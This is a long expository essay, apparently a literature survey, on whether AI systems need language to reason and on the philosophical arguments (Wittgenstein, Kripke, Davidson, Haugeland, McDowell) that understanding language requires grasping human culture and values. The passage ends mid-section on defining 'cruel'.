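AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. At each turn, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure then tried those moves several turns ahead and usually found better ones than the network had suggested. After each game, the program adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the search results and its predictions closer to the game's actual outcome. The improved network guided a better search, which in turn produced better examples for training the network. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0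 against the version that had defeated Lee. Later in 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same approach to master chess and shogi as well.

On the way, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered patterns of play that people had developed over centuries, and it did so in days without reading a word about Go. This is weaker evidence against Jilk than it seems, because Jilk had already allowed that machines could teach themselves quickly in narrow domains like this. A computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Research on new alloys lacks these advantages, because each experiment takes time and nobody has a complete list of the rules.

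These programs were also far from general. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, so its chess network could not play Go. A person who plays chess can learn checkers in a few minutes from a friend's explanation. People also gave the programs the rules and decided what counted as winning, things a scientist often has to work out.

### A small network for visual puzzles

The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require reasoning closer to the kind that Lupyan and colleagues expect to be hard without language. Each puzzle is wordless and shows two or three pairs of colored grids. A single rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, perhaps by reflecting a shape or filling in an outline. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

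*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network for such puzzles. It has about 7 million parameters, the numbers a network learns, whereas large language models have hundreds of billions or more. The network stores the puzzle, its current answer and a scratch memory. It updates the scratch memory six times, then revises the answer, and repeats this cycle many times. Jolicoeur-Martineau compares the scratch memory to the reasoning steps that a language model writes out, but the memory contains numbers instead of words.

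| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The network beat several leading language models of the time, though not the best. The paper on it won the first prize for papers in that year's contest, according to the contest's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The network's performance shows that a system can solve some problems about abstract relations without ever encountering language.

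Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, found that the ability is much narrower than the scores suggest. They tested a public version of the network that solved 40% of 400 puzzles. Along with the grids, the network receives a label identifying each puzzle, which a person would not need. When the researchers kept the grids the same but replaced the labels with a blank or with random ones, the score fell to zero. They suspect that the label retrieves a procedure for that particular puzzle, but they did not look inside the network to check.

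The score also depended on repeated attempts. The network normally attempts 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, with different colors, rotations or positions, and gives the most common answer. With a single attempt it solved 29.25% of the puzzles. Later rounds of revision added little, raising the score from 38.25% after the first round to 40.5% at the end.

Each kind of puzzle also required separate training, and sometimes a different design. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best network for Sudoku solved 87.4% of very hard puzzles, but a network with the same design solved none of the mazes in another test. A second design solved 85.3% of the mazes but did worse at Sudoku. The Tiny Recursive Model shows that machines can do some abstract reasoning without language, but it is no more general than AlphaZero.

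### Pictures with and without captions

Language-trained and language-free systems usually differ in size, design and training data, so a difference in their scores is weak evidence about the effect of language. Fan, Tong and colleagues removed most of these differences in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025). They asked why CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with their captions, tended to produce better vision systems for answering questions about pictures than methods that learn from pictures alone. The captions might have been the reason, but CLIP's developers had also used far more pictures, and more varied ones.

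The researchers trained both types of network on the same 2 billion images from the web. One type was also trained on the captions, while the other used DINOv2, a method that learns from different views of the same picture and needs no text. The networks ranged from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. To test what each network had learned, the researchers connected it to the same language model, which then answered questions from 16 tests about pictures.

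Captions helped the smaller networks, but the advantage disappeared as the networks grew. Networks trained with captions improved little beyond 3 billion parameters, while those trained without them kept improving and could do better on average from 5 billion parameters on. The advantage of captions was clearest on questions that required reading text or charts in a picture, but the largest caption-free network closed that gap too after seeing 8 billion images, counting repeats.

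A network trained only on pictures could learn to read because many web images contain writing, on signs, labels and diagrams. Fan and colleagues tested this explanation by training networks of 2 billion parameters on selected images. Each network processed 2 billion images in total, so images in the smaller selections were repeated.

| Training | Average score | Score on text and charts |
|---|---|---|
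| With captions, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 |
| No captions, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| No captions, only images containing text (50.3%) | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| No captions, only charts, tables and documents (1.3%) | 53.7 | 40.4 |

The choice of pictures mattered more than the captions. This weakens one piece of evidence Lupyan and colleagues cite, that adding language to an image network makes its representations much more like people's. Some of that improvement may have come from the pictures that accompanied the language, although Fan and colleagues measured answers to questions, not similarity to human vision. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025), which addressed the same question, recommends comparisons on billions of images and describes combining the two methods as promising.

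Fan and colleagues also compared how their networks represented pictures with how a language model represented the matching captions. The more images a network was trained on without captions, the more similar its representations were to the language model's. Some of the structure in a vocabulary must therefore also be present in pictures. This is easier to believe for categories whose members look alike, such as cats and bridges, than for mortgages and alibis.

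The experiment shows that a machine can learn to see well without anyone describing what it sees. It does not show what a machine could do with no language at all, because the best small network learned from pictures full of writing, and a language model answered all the questions.

### LeCun's case for learning from the world

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, thinks the AI industry relies too much on text. After a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was a person, Browning and LeCun argued in an essay that language conveys very little by itself. The sentence "The box was in the pen" makes sense only to someone who knows about the sizes of boxes, playpens and ink pens. Speakers can be brief because they share an understanding of the world that they never put into words. Browning and LeCun concluded that a system trained only on language "will never approximate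 human intelligence."

Some of their examples are out of date. They wrote that such systems could explain long division but not do it, and could keep track of only about a paragraph of text. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Their point about physical skill does not depend on those examples, since a model that can describe how to surf still cannot surf.

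LeCun has not changed his mind. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he called language models useful but said that they would not lead to real intelligence, as Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reported. In an interview in November, he supported this with a calculation, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). The public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces, at about three bytes each. That is a little under 100 terabytes, and a person would need thousands of years to read it. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and her optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

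16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By these figures, a four-year-old has taken in as much data through her eyes as the largest language models get from text. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI and that machines have to learn how the real world works.

The two totals are hard to compare, because bytes do not measure how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes and learns almost nothing from it. A physics textbook takes up a few megabytes. If Lupyan and colleagues are right, text is so compact because generations of people have already decided what to leave out. People blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still reach human-level intelligence. LeCun could answer, correctly, that they learn about the physical world through touch and movement, but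 his argument would then need a different calculation.

His position is also compatible with the claim that language is necessary for human-level intelligence, since he says only that it is not sufficient. A machine that learned physics from video and was then trained on a library of books could prove him right without refuting that claim.

LeCun wants to build world models, systems that predict what will happen next, especially after a given action. He left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, AMI, to build them. It raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, and aims to build systems that understand the world, remember, reason and plan. His preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next scene instead of every pixel. A system watching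 a road can then predict where a car is heading without predicting how each leaf beside the road will move. Pascale Fung of AMI argued at a machine learning conference in July 2026 that this design has a structural advantage over models that generate the scene itself, as 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reported.

There is little public evidence for judging AMI's progress. In March 2026, LeCun gave no definite date for a first model. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report from September, describes AMI and its competitors as very secretive about their advances.

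Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes related research by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun, a professor at New York University, on working out what would have happened if a machine had acted differently. In their example, a boat crosses a river with a hidden current. The model predicts where the boat will be after steering left, but the boat ends up two meters farther downstream. To estimate where it would have been after steering right, the system adds the same two meters to its prediction for steering right. This works over short periods because the effects of steering and current each grow in proportion to time, while the effect of their interaction grows with the square of time and stays very small.

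The method needs no language. The researchers added only a small predictor to existing image networks that had learned without captions. The method also bears on Bermúdez's view that only sentences let a thinker examine its own thoughts, since the system compares a prediction with the outcome and uses the error. But it corrects a number and does not check whether its reasoning was sound. The result is a useful piece of physical reasoning, but it is still far from AMI's goal of a general intelligence.

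### Why language-trained systems lead

By late 2026, language-trained systems were far ahead even on tests that contain no language, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle worlds that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own software, which preserves more of the model's reasoning between moves. ASCII.jp reports that it solved 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median person. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on such a limited test does not prove general intelligence.

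Scores have also risen sharply on ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark on which the Tiny Recursive Model scored 7.8%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. It credits the contest's gains to symbolic reasoning and to systems that adapt to each puzzle as they solve it. Neither technique requires language in principle, so this result is weaker evidence than Astra's about what language contributes.

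Robots have made slower progress. Vincent Mitchell of General Intuition, which builds world models, said in November 2026 that AI had already passed people at many digital tasks but was only getting started in the physical world, according to ETN's *Kielimallit eivät riitä roboteille*. He expects thousands of kinds of specialized robots soon, but thinks a general-purpose one is much harder to build than a language model. The lead of language-trained systems is therefore limited to work that someone can do at a computer.

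Mitchell attributes robots' slower progress to a shortage of data. Language models could learn from the internet, but there is no comparable collection of data on robots' actions and their results. If he is right, language models might be ahead only because text was plentiful.

But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. LeCun's calculation implies that a few years of video contains as many bytes as all public text, and video is not scarce. General Intuition draws on a service whose users upload billions of video game recordings every year. One of its models, MIRA, trained on 10,000 hours of a single game, soccer played with cars. That is more than half the hours that LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. MIRA can simulate a four-player match in real time, responding to each player's controls, but a child with that much experience can do far more.

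The subject matter of the data seems to matter more. Ten thousand hours of one game contain very little about anything else, whereas text covers nearly everything people have thought worth recording. Text also includes people's reasons. A video of an engineer at her desk would show which beam she chose, but her report would explain why she rejected the others. This favors Lupyan and colleagues, though the benefit might come from the human knowledge in text rather than from its expression in language.

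Researchers could separate the effects of knowledge and language only by training a machine on a comparable amount of human knowledge with the language taken out. Such a collection may not be possible. The web images that Fan and colleagues used contained a lot of writing even without their captions. Blueprints have labels, and programmers name the parts of their code with ordinary words. Mathematical proofs written entirely in symbols come closest, but they cover only one subject. Giving a machine most of what people know will also mean giving it language, which is a good reason to accept the practical reading for machines that learn from human records.

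The present gap between machines that learn from language and those that learn without it may partly reflect what companies chose to fund. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, describes unprecedented commercial investment in the bet that learning patterns in language on a large enough scale could produce superhuman AI. He thinks there is far more to intelligence than language, and cites young children as evidence. Companies have not yet invested as much in machines that learn without language. The gap is also too recent to predict that no other approach will ever close it.

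## Arguments that meaning depends on a shared way of life

The culture claim is that understanding language as people do requires grasping human culture and values. Much of the philosophical case for it goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that words have meaning only within activities that people share. *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) starts from Augustine's simple picture of language, in which every word stands for an object and a child learns words by seeing what adults point to. Wittgenstein then imagines a language that fits this picture, in which a builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings the stone. The assistant understands "slab" when he knows what to do on hearing it. Even in this simple language, pointing at a slab and saying the word would not be enough to teach it, because the same pointing with different training would produce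 a different understanding.

Wittgenstein uses the term "language-game" for words together with the activities around them, and he writes that "to imagine a language means to imagine a form of life." A form of life is the set of shared activities and reactions within which words have their use. The expression occurs only three times in the book, as Hacker notes, so readers have to judge from the examples whether it means what all human beings do or the ways of one people.

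### The pupil who adds two

Wittgenstein's main example is an arithmetic lesson. A pupil has learned to write out series of numbers, and his teacher has tested him up to 1000. When she tells him to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. She protests, and he answers that he went on in the same way. He seems to understand her order as other people would understand an order to add 2 until he reaches 1000, then 4 until he reaches 2000, then 6 for the next thousand, with the step growing in the same way after that. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip toward the wrist.

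The teacher will want to say that this is not what she meant. But when she gave the order, she was not thinking of the step from 1000 to 1002, let alone the step from 100,034 to 100,036. She could explain that she meant him to write the next number but one after every number, but he might follow that instruction in his own way too. Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets", meaning that any explanation of a rule can be misunderstood in the same way as the rule itself.

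If following a rule always meant choosing an interpretation, any action would fit the rule under one interpretation and break it under another, so nobody could follow the rule correctly or incorrectly. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it. Someone who has run out of reasons for following a rule as they do can say only, "This is simply what I do." People follow a signpost, for example, because they have learned to react to signposts in a certain way and there is a custom of using them.

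Such customs work only if people's reactions mostly match. If people got a different length every time they put a ruler to the same table, nobody would call it measuring. When an imaginary objector asks whether human agreement then decides what is true, Wittgenstein replies that people agree in the language they use, which is agreement in form of life rather than in opinions. For example, a shared way of measuring lets two carpenters disagree about a table's length.

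The argument explains why definitions alone can't teach anyone a language, but its example, adding 2, involves no obvious values. The reactions the argument depends on may also come more from human nature than from any one culture. Wittgenstein says an explorer would interpret an unknown language by reference to "the common behaviour of mankind", which is much broader than the customs of one people.

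When a word concerns values, the argument implies that learning it requires some grasp of other speakers' values. No definition of "rude" settles whether a blunt refusal is rude, so a learner has to work out from examples how other speakers would apply the word to new cases. To do that, she needs some sense of what offends them and why. John McDowell later developed this use of the argument.

### Plus and quus

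Saul Kripke gave the puzzle a sharper form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A skeptic tells her that the answer should be 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

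Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. The skeptic grants that her memory is perfect and that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus rather than quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that such a fact would have to settle what she meant and also show that she *ought* to answer 125, not merely that she will.

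Kripke's skeptic rejects at least ten candidates. Her past answers fail because they fit both functions. She might say that she adds by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The skeptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the usual results only for small heaps. She might point out that she is disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry a digit, she is disposed to give a wrong answer, and nothing in that disposition makes the answer wrong. Finally, she might insist that meaning plus is a basic fact about her that needs no explanation. Kripke concedes that this may be irrefutable but calls it desperate, because it leaves mysterious how a state of a finite mind could cover infinitely many sums.

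If no fact settles what anyone means, all words seem to be meaningless, including the skeptic's. Kripke avoids this conclusion by asking when people are entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". His answer, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is that they may say so when her sums agree with theirs often enough. Everyday life depends on such agreement. A customer can buy five red apples because he and the grocer apply "five", "red" and "apple" in the same way. If a man had been alone on an island since birth, nobody could tell whether his answers were right or only seemed right to him, so on this account talk of meaning makes sense only within a community.

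Kripke's solution treats a community differently from a lone speaker. Wright (1984) disagrees with Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein but agrees that Wittgenstein draws this contrast. Yet a community may be no better off. It has also done only a finite number of sums, so a skeptic can ask what makes it true that its members all meant plus. Kripke could accept that nothing does, and say that justification ends with their agreement. But then it is unclear why it couldn't end with one person's settled habits. Wittgenstein mocks the idea of confirming one memory by another, comparing it to buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that a story is true. Agreement among neighbors who learned to add from one another might likewise provide no independent check.

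Wittgenstein may not have thought that meaning requires an actual community. He imagines people who speak only in monologue, and says that an explorer who watched them might succeed in translating their language. He does rule out a private language for sensations. A man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain private sensation has no way to check that he is using "S" correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* warns that any account of this argument, including what it is meant to prove, is controversial. If the passage about monologues is a guide, words need a practice that others could learn, whether or not anyone else has learned it. A castaway's habits might then be enough, without a shared culture.

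### Chomsky's inner language

Noam Chomsky rejects the assumption that a language is something a community shares. In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, he calls the everyday notion of a language "an obscure sociopolitical concept" that no serious study of language uses. Norwegians and Swedes, for example, can largely understand each other yet count as speaking two languages. For Chomsky, a language is a state of a system in one person's mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Noam Chomsky*, he thinks this system develops much as bodily organs do, with its details depending on the speech a child encounters.

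On this view, someone can follow a rule that nobody else follows, so agreement with others can't be what makes it a rule. A young child who says "sleeped" and "bringed" speaks differently from every adult around her, but she makes these mistakes so regularly that she seems to be using a rule.

Chomsky devoted a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986) to Kripke's argument. *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply* judges Chomsky's answer inadequate, though instructive. One difficulty is that the skeptic can ask the same question about the inner system that he asked about the woman's dispositions. A brain is finite and sometimes makes errors, and a description of what it does will not show which outputs are errors. A linguist can reply that the child's rule is part of the simplest theory that explains her speech, and that other sciences accept theories on such grounds without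 disproving every bizarre alternative. This is a good reply to someone who wants evidence for the rule, but it less clearly addresses Kripke's question about what makes an answer correct.

Even if Chomsky is right about what a language is, understanding language could still require grasping culture. To understand language as people do, a host needs both an inner system that forms past tenses and puts words in order and the cultural knowledge to recognize "I've got an early start on Sunday" as a way to decline dinner.

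### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson argued that we can understand someone only if we assume they agree with us about a good deal. He imagined an interpreter trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or bilingual helper, a task he called radical interpretation. *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* points out that Davidson wanted to reconstruct what people's understanding rests on, not to describe how they ordinarily listen.

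The interpreter can observe when the stranger accepts a sentence as true. But she faces a circle, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*. She can't tell what the sentence means without knowing what the stranger believes, and she can't tell what he believes without knowing what his sentences mean. Suppose he says "gavu" whenever it rains. The word might mean "It's raining", or it might mean "It's sunny" if he is always wrong about the weather.

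Davidson breaks the circle with the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and consistent, by her own standards, and works out what his words mean on that basis. Without this assumption, no behavior would count as evidence for one translation over another. The stranger can still be wrong about many things, but the interpreter can identify his mistakes only after she has found enough agreement to know what he is talking about.

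The same problem arises with desires. Suppose a woman shouts "moku!" at a toddler who is walking toward a river. She probably means "Come back!" if she wants him to be safe, but she might mean "Keep going!" if she wants him to drown. As *Finding Value in Davidson* (Myers, 2020) explains, Davidson therefore held that an interpreter has to work out a speaker's desires together with her beliefs and meanings. He thought this required a second principle of charity, which is to assume that the speaker mostly wants things that it makes sense to want.

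According to Marcia Cavell's introduction to Davidson's *Problems of Rationality*, he thought that understanding another person presumes shared evaluations as well as shared beliefs, and that two people can disagree about values only within a common framework. He also allowed that what is right or valuable varies with time, place and local custom. An interpreter has to learn these customs before she can tell whether she and another person really disagree. For example, a newcomer who bluntly declines a dinner invitation may mean to be as considerate as someone who makes a gentle excuse.

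This is the most direct argument for the culture claim, because it implies that understanding even a shout by a river involves values. But the values it requires are very general. People in all cultures want to eat, avoid injury and keep children alive, and other animals share some of these wants. The argument does not show that an interpreter needs to know how people in one city turn down invitations in order to understand anything they say.

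The interpreter may not need to share every value she recognizes either. A historian can make sense of a duelist's letters by supposing that he cared more about his honor than his life, even if she finds this absurd. Davidson could reply that she learned what honor meant to such people by starting from values she does share, such as wanting others' respect. This seems right for human interpreters, who always have values of their own to start from. But a mind that knew about many values and had none of its own might be able to do the same.

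Dresner (2011), in *The Principle of Charity and Intercultural Communication*, recommends the debate over the principle of charity to people who study communication between cultures. The principle can also mislead interpreters in this field, because someone who assumes agreement too readily may mistake a foreign custom for a familiar one and hear a polite refusal as a promise to come another day.

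### Communication without conventions

Davidson later denied, in "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs" (1986), that communication depends on shared conventions. The title comes from Mrs. Malaprop, a character in an eighteenth-century comedy, who says it when she means "a nice arrangement of epithets." Audiences understand her at once, though no convention of English makes "epitaphs" mean "epithets."

Davidson explained this by distinguishing a listener's prior theory, which is what she expects a speaker's words to mean, from her passing theory, which is how she interprets them on a given occasion. Mrs. Malaprop's listeners first expect "epitaphs" to mean inscriptions on tombs, then change their interpretation as she speaks. Communication succeeds if speaker and listener end up with the same passing theory, even if they started with different expectations. Davidson concluded that there is no such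 thing as a language, if a language is a structure of conventions that people first master and then apply.

If Davidson's later view is right, understanding someone does not strictly require sharing the conventions of her culture. But a listener who can't rely on convention has to rely more on what the speaker probably wants. A listener who sees that Mrs. Malaprop is boasting about her way with words can work out that she means something a person might boast about. The view therefore weakens the case for shared conventions but gives more importance to shared values. Conventions still make understanding much easier. People can correct two of Mrs. Malaprop's words because she uses most of the others in the ordinary way.

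### Haugeland's four holisms

In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland asked what a machine would need to understand ordinary text, and argued that nobody can understand text one piece at a time. He described four kinds of holism, or ways in which understanding a part depends on a larger whole. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, explains them and applies them to language models.

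**Holism of intentional interpretation.** An observer can't interpret one chess move without interpreting the others, because a move makes sense only in the position that earlier moves produced. Human behavior is similar. The lecture notes in Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* give the example of someone who lies down in the middle of a road. He may be tired, he may be protesting against heavy trucks, or he may think he is a strip of asphalt. The best explanation depends on what else he believes, as Davidson would agree.

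**Common-sense holism** is the view that any piece of everyday knowledge might matter for understanding the next sentence, including knowledge that dictionaries and grammar books don't supply. Haugeland gives the example "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." Grammar allows "it" to be the bathtub, but readers know that it is the raincoat because they know what people do with wet coats. Similarly, when a sentence says that a toreador's pants "seemed painted on", readers understand that they were very tight.

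**Situation holism.** In one of Haugeland's stories, a man called Khoja sees the moon at the bottom of a well and tries to pull it out with a hook on a rope. The hook catches on a rock. He pulls until it comes loose, falls on his back, sees the moon in the sky and feels proud of having put it back. To follow the story, a reader needs general knowledge about wells and hooks, but also has to keep track of both what is happening and what Khoja thinks is happening.

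**Existential holism.** Haugeland argues that translating a story can require seeing that someone was embarrassed, and that seeing this takes a sense of oneself as someone whose dignity can suffer. His example is about a friend whose tame rat followed her around campus. A dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up the leg of her jeans that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and passersby applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting simplicity or stupidity and others bashfulness. A translator can choose correctly only if she sees that the woman was embarrassed.

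Haugeland makes a similar point with a fable by Aesop. A snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off its tail. The snake takes revenge on the farmer's animals, and the farmer then brings it a gift and proposes that they call it even. The snake refuses because the farmer will never forget his son and it will never forget its tail. A reader who took injuries to be debts that cancel out would think the snake had made a mistake. Haugeland writes that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn," and he concludes from such cases that only a being that cares about who it is can really read.

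The translation example supports the culture claim. To choose the right German word, a translator has to know that undressing in public is embarrassing, which means knowing a social norm and how people feel about breaking it. But Haugeland also needs the premise that only someone who can be embarrassed can recognize embarrassment, and his examples don't establish that. A translator who had read thousands of embarrassing stories might choose the right word without ever having felt embarrassed.

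Human readers can't settle whether understanding requires a self that can suffer embarrassment, because they all have one. Language models might, and Lemelin grants that current ones seem to satisfy every requirement except existential holism. ChatGPT's answer to him was that the raincoat was the wet item, with an explanation of why the sentence would make little sense otherwise. He defends Haugeland's conclusion by treating care as a condition for reading at all. On this view, a system that cares about nothing does not understand, however good its answers are.

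Lemelin takes this notion of care from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Someone who cares, in this sense, is a person whose own existence matters to her. She has inherited a past she did not choose, is absorbed in present activities, and looks ahead to what she might become. A biologist studying cell division, for example, tries to get the details right partly because her work matters to who she is. Lemelin may be right that care makes human understanding what it is. But if care is part of the definition of understanding, a system without cares could not disprove his view by succeeding at translation or conversation, and the view would not predict any task at which such a system must fail.

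### Dreyfus and the unwritten background

Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known early critic of AI, also drew on Heidegger. He argued that common sense is mostly unstated and always changing, so nobody could write it all down as facts with rules for applying them. This is close to Wittgenstein's point about the pupil. A machine with a million facts would need rules for deciding which ones matter to a given sentence, and further rules for applying those rules.

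In 1980, he and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning a skill: beginner, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Beginners follow explicit rules, while experts recognize familiar situations and act without consulting rules. The brothers argued that machines could never become experts, because experts do not rely on rules and machines have no living bodies.

The Cyc project later tried to write down common sense. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, it accumulated 25 million common-sense facts over 40 years without producing anything like the background that people have. This supports Dreyfus's criticism of the method. But language models learn from examples instead of lists of rules and facts, which makes them more like his experts than his beginners, and they can handle sentences that the systems he criticized could not.

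The column argues that language models are unlikely to acquire this background either, because people can't write down knowledge they are unaware of having. That doesn't follow, because people's writing can depend on knowledge that it never states. As Lupyan and colleagues argue, a system that learns to predict text can pick up much of what its writers take for granted. Dreyfus was right that understanding depends on a background of practice, but he did not show that only someone with a body who takes part in the practice can acquire that background.

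### Literal meaning

An opposing view is that culture has little to do with the meaning of most sentences. Anyone who knows the grammar and vocabulary can grasp a sentence's literal meaning, and needs to know about the speaker's way of life only to work out why she said it. *Common Sense in Semantics* defends the ordinary notion of literal meaning against philosophers who have tried to eliminate it. On this view, taking "I've got an early start on Sunday" as a refusal belongs to pragmatics, the study of how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond what the words say.

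The philosopher John Searle argued that even literal meaning depends on a background of practices. "Cut" seems to mean the same thing in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who slices the lawn with a knife or runs a mower over the cake has not done what the speaker asked. A defender of literal meaning could answer that the person did cut the grass and only misjudged what the speaker wanted.

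This answer preserves literal meaning by reducing it to very little. Someone who grasped only that much could perhaps follow a bus timetable or a proof with little knowledge of the culture, but would often not know how to carry out a simple request. The claim that understanding language requires grasping culture is about understanding language as people do, which includes knowing that a request to "cut the grass" calls for a mower.

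### How much culture the arguments require

How much a speaker has to know about other people's way of life depends on the words.

| Words | What a speaker has to grasp | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| "Add 2", "longer than" | How to continue from examples and get stable results | Perhaps any beings that count and measure |
| "Pain", "Come back!" | How people react to injury and danger, and what they want | People in general |
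| "Rude", "sheepish" | What offends or embarrasses people in a given society | One culture, or several similar ones |

An alien that wrote 1002 after 1000 would meet every requirement of Wittgenstein's lesson, but it might not know what people value. The word "pain" would be harder for it to learn. Wittgenstein suggests that a child who is hurt first cries and then learns from adults to use words in place of crying. An alien that never cried would have to learn from observation what the child already feels. To use "rude" correctly, it would also have to learn which remarks offend people in a particular place.

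Every natural language has words of all these kinds, and someone who could use only the number words of Spanish would not understand Spanish as its speakers do. Understanding a whole language therefore takes a grasp of what people generally want and fear, and of some values particular to its speakers. But none of the arguments shows that understanding language requires knowing any one culture, since a person can learn Spanish without knowing anything about Japan.

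If Wittgenstein and Davidson are right about what understanding is, their account applies to any possible mind and supports the strict reading of the culture claim. It doesn't imply that every mind must acquire its grasp of culture as children do, by growing up among speakers. Wittgenstein says that pointing to things is an important part of teaching words because "it is so with human beings", and adds that one could imagine it otherwise.

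## Words that describe and evaluate at once

To call a remark rude is to say that it was likely to offend someone, and also to criticize it. Philosophers call concepts like this thick, because they describe and evaluate at once. Bernard Williams introduced the label in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), where his examples include treachery, brutality, courage and gratitude. Thin concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, evaluate without describing much. Hearing only that Tom did something bad doesn't tell us whether he robbed a bank or forgot a birthday, but hearing that he did something cowardly tells us that he shrank from a danger or difficulty.

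According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams thought that the use of a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether someone was a coward depends on what they did, and people often have a reason not to do something because it would be cowardly. Many thick concepts also belong to particular ways of life. "Chaste" has a point only where people accept a certain kind of sexual morality.

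Thick concepts provide the most direct argument that understanding language requires grasping human culture and values. Ordinary talk about people is full of them. If nobody can apply "cruel" to new cases without knowing what its users care about, then nobody can fully understand English without grasping some of its speakers' values. John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives the main defense of that premise.

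### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval instead of beliefs about facts. Non-cognitivists often divide the meaning of a word like "courageous" into a description that picks out certain acts and a favorable attitude toward those acts. McDowell asked what would follow if this division were always possible.

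McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who watches its members without trying to understand what they admire. If a description alone settled which acts the virtue word applies to, the outsider could learn that description and predict which new acts the members would use the word for. McDowell doubts that anyone could always do this. If he is right, there are words that nobody can learn to use from a description alone.

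McDowell's premise is that the outsider has to grasp the community's values, but does not have to share them. In a passage quoted by Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, he says there need be no difficulty about an outsider who predicts correctly without admiring anything. He sees a difficulty if the outsider predicts correctly "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration".

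Later philosophers call the idea behind the premise shapelessness. Anyone can neutrally describe what happens in a cruel act, such as someone kicking a dog or leaving a letter unanswered. But cruel acts differ so much that, on this view, all they have in common is what is bad about them. Someone who doesn't see what is bad about the kick therefore won't see what it has in common with the unanswered letter.

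McDowell supported his argument with Wittgenstein's point that past examples of a word's use do not by themselves settle how to apply it to new cases. Blomberg thinks the argument is better without this point. It applies to all words, including purely descriptive ones, so it can't show that thick concepts are special.

### Trying to define "cruel"

One way to test McDowell's premise is to look for a definition of "cruel" that contains no evaluation. A simple attempt would be:

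*An act is cruel if it causes great suffering.*

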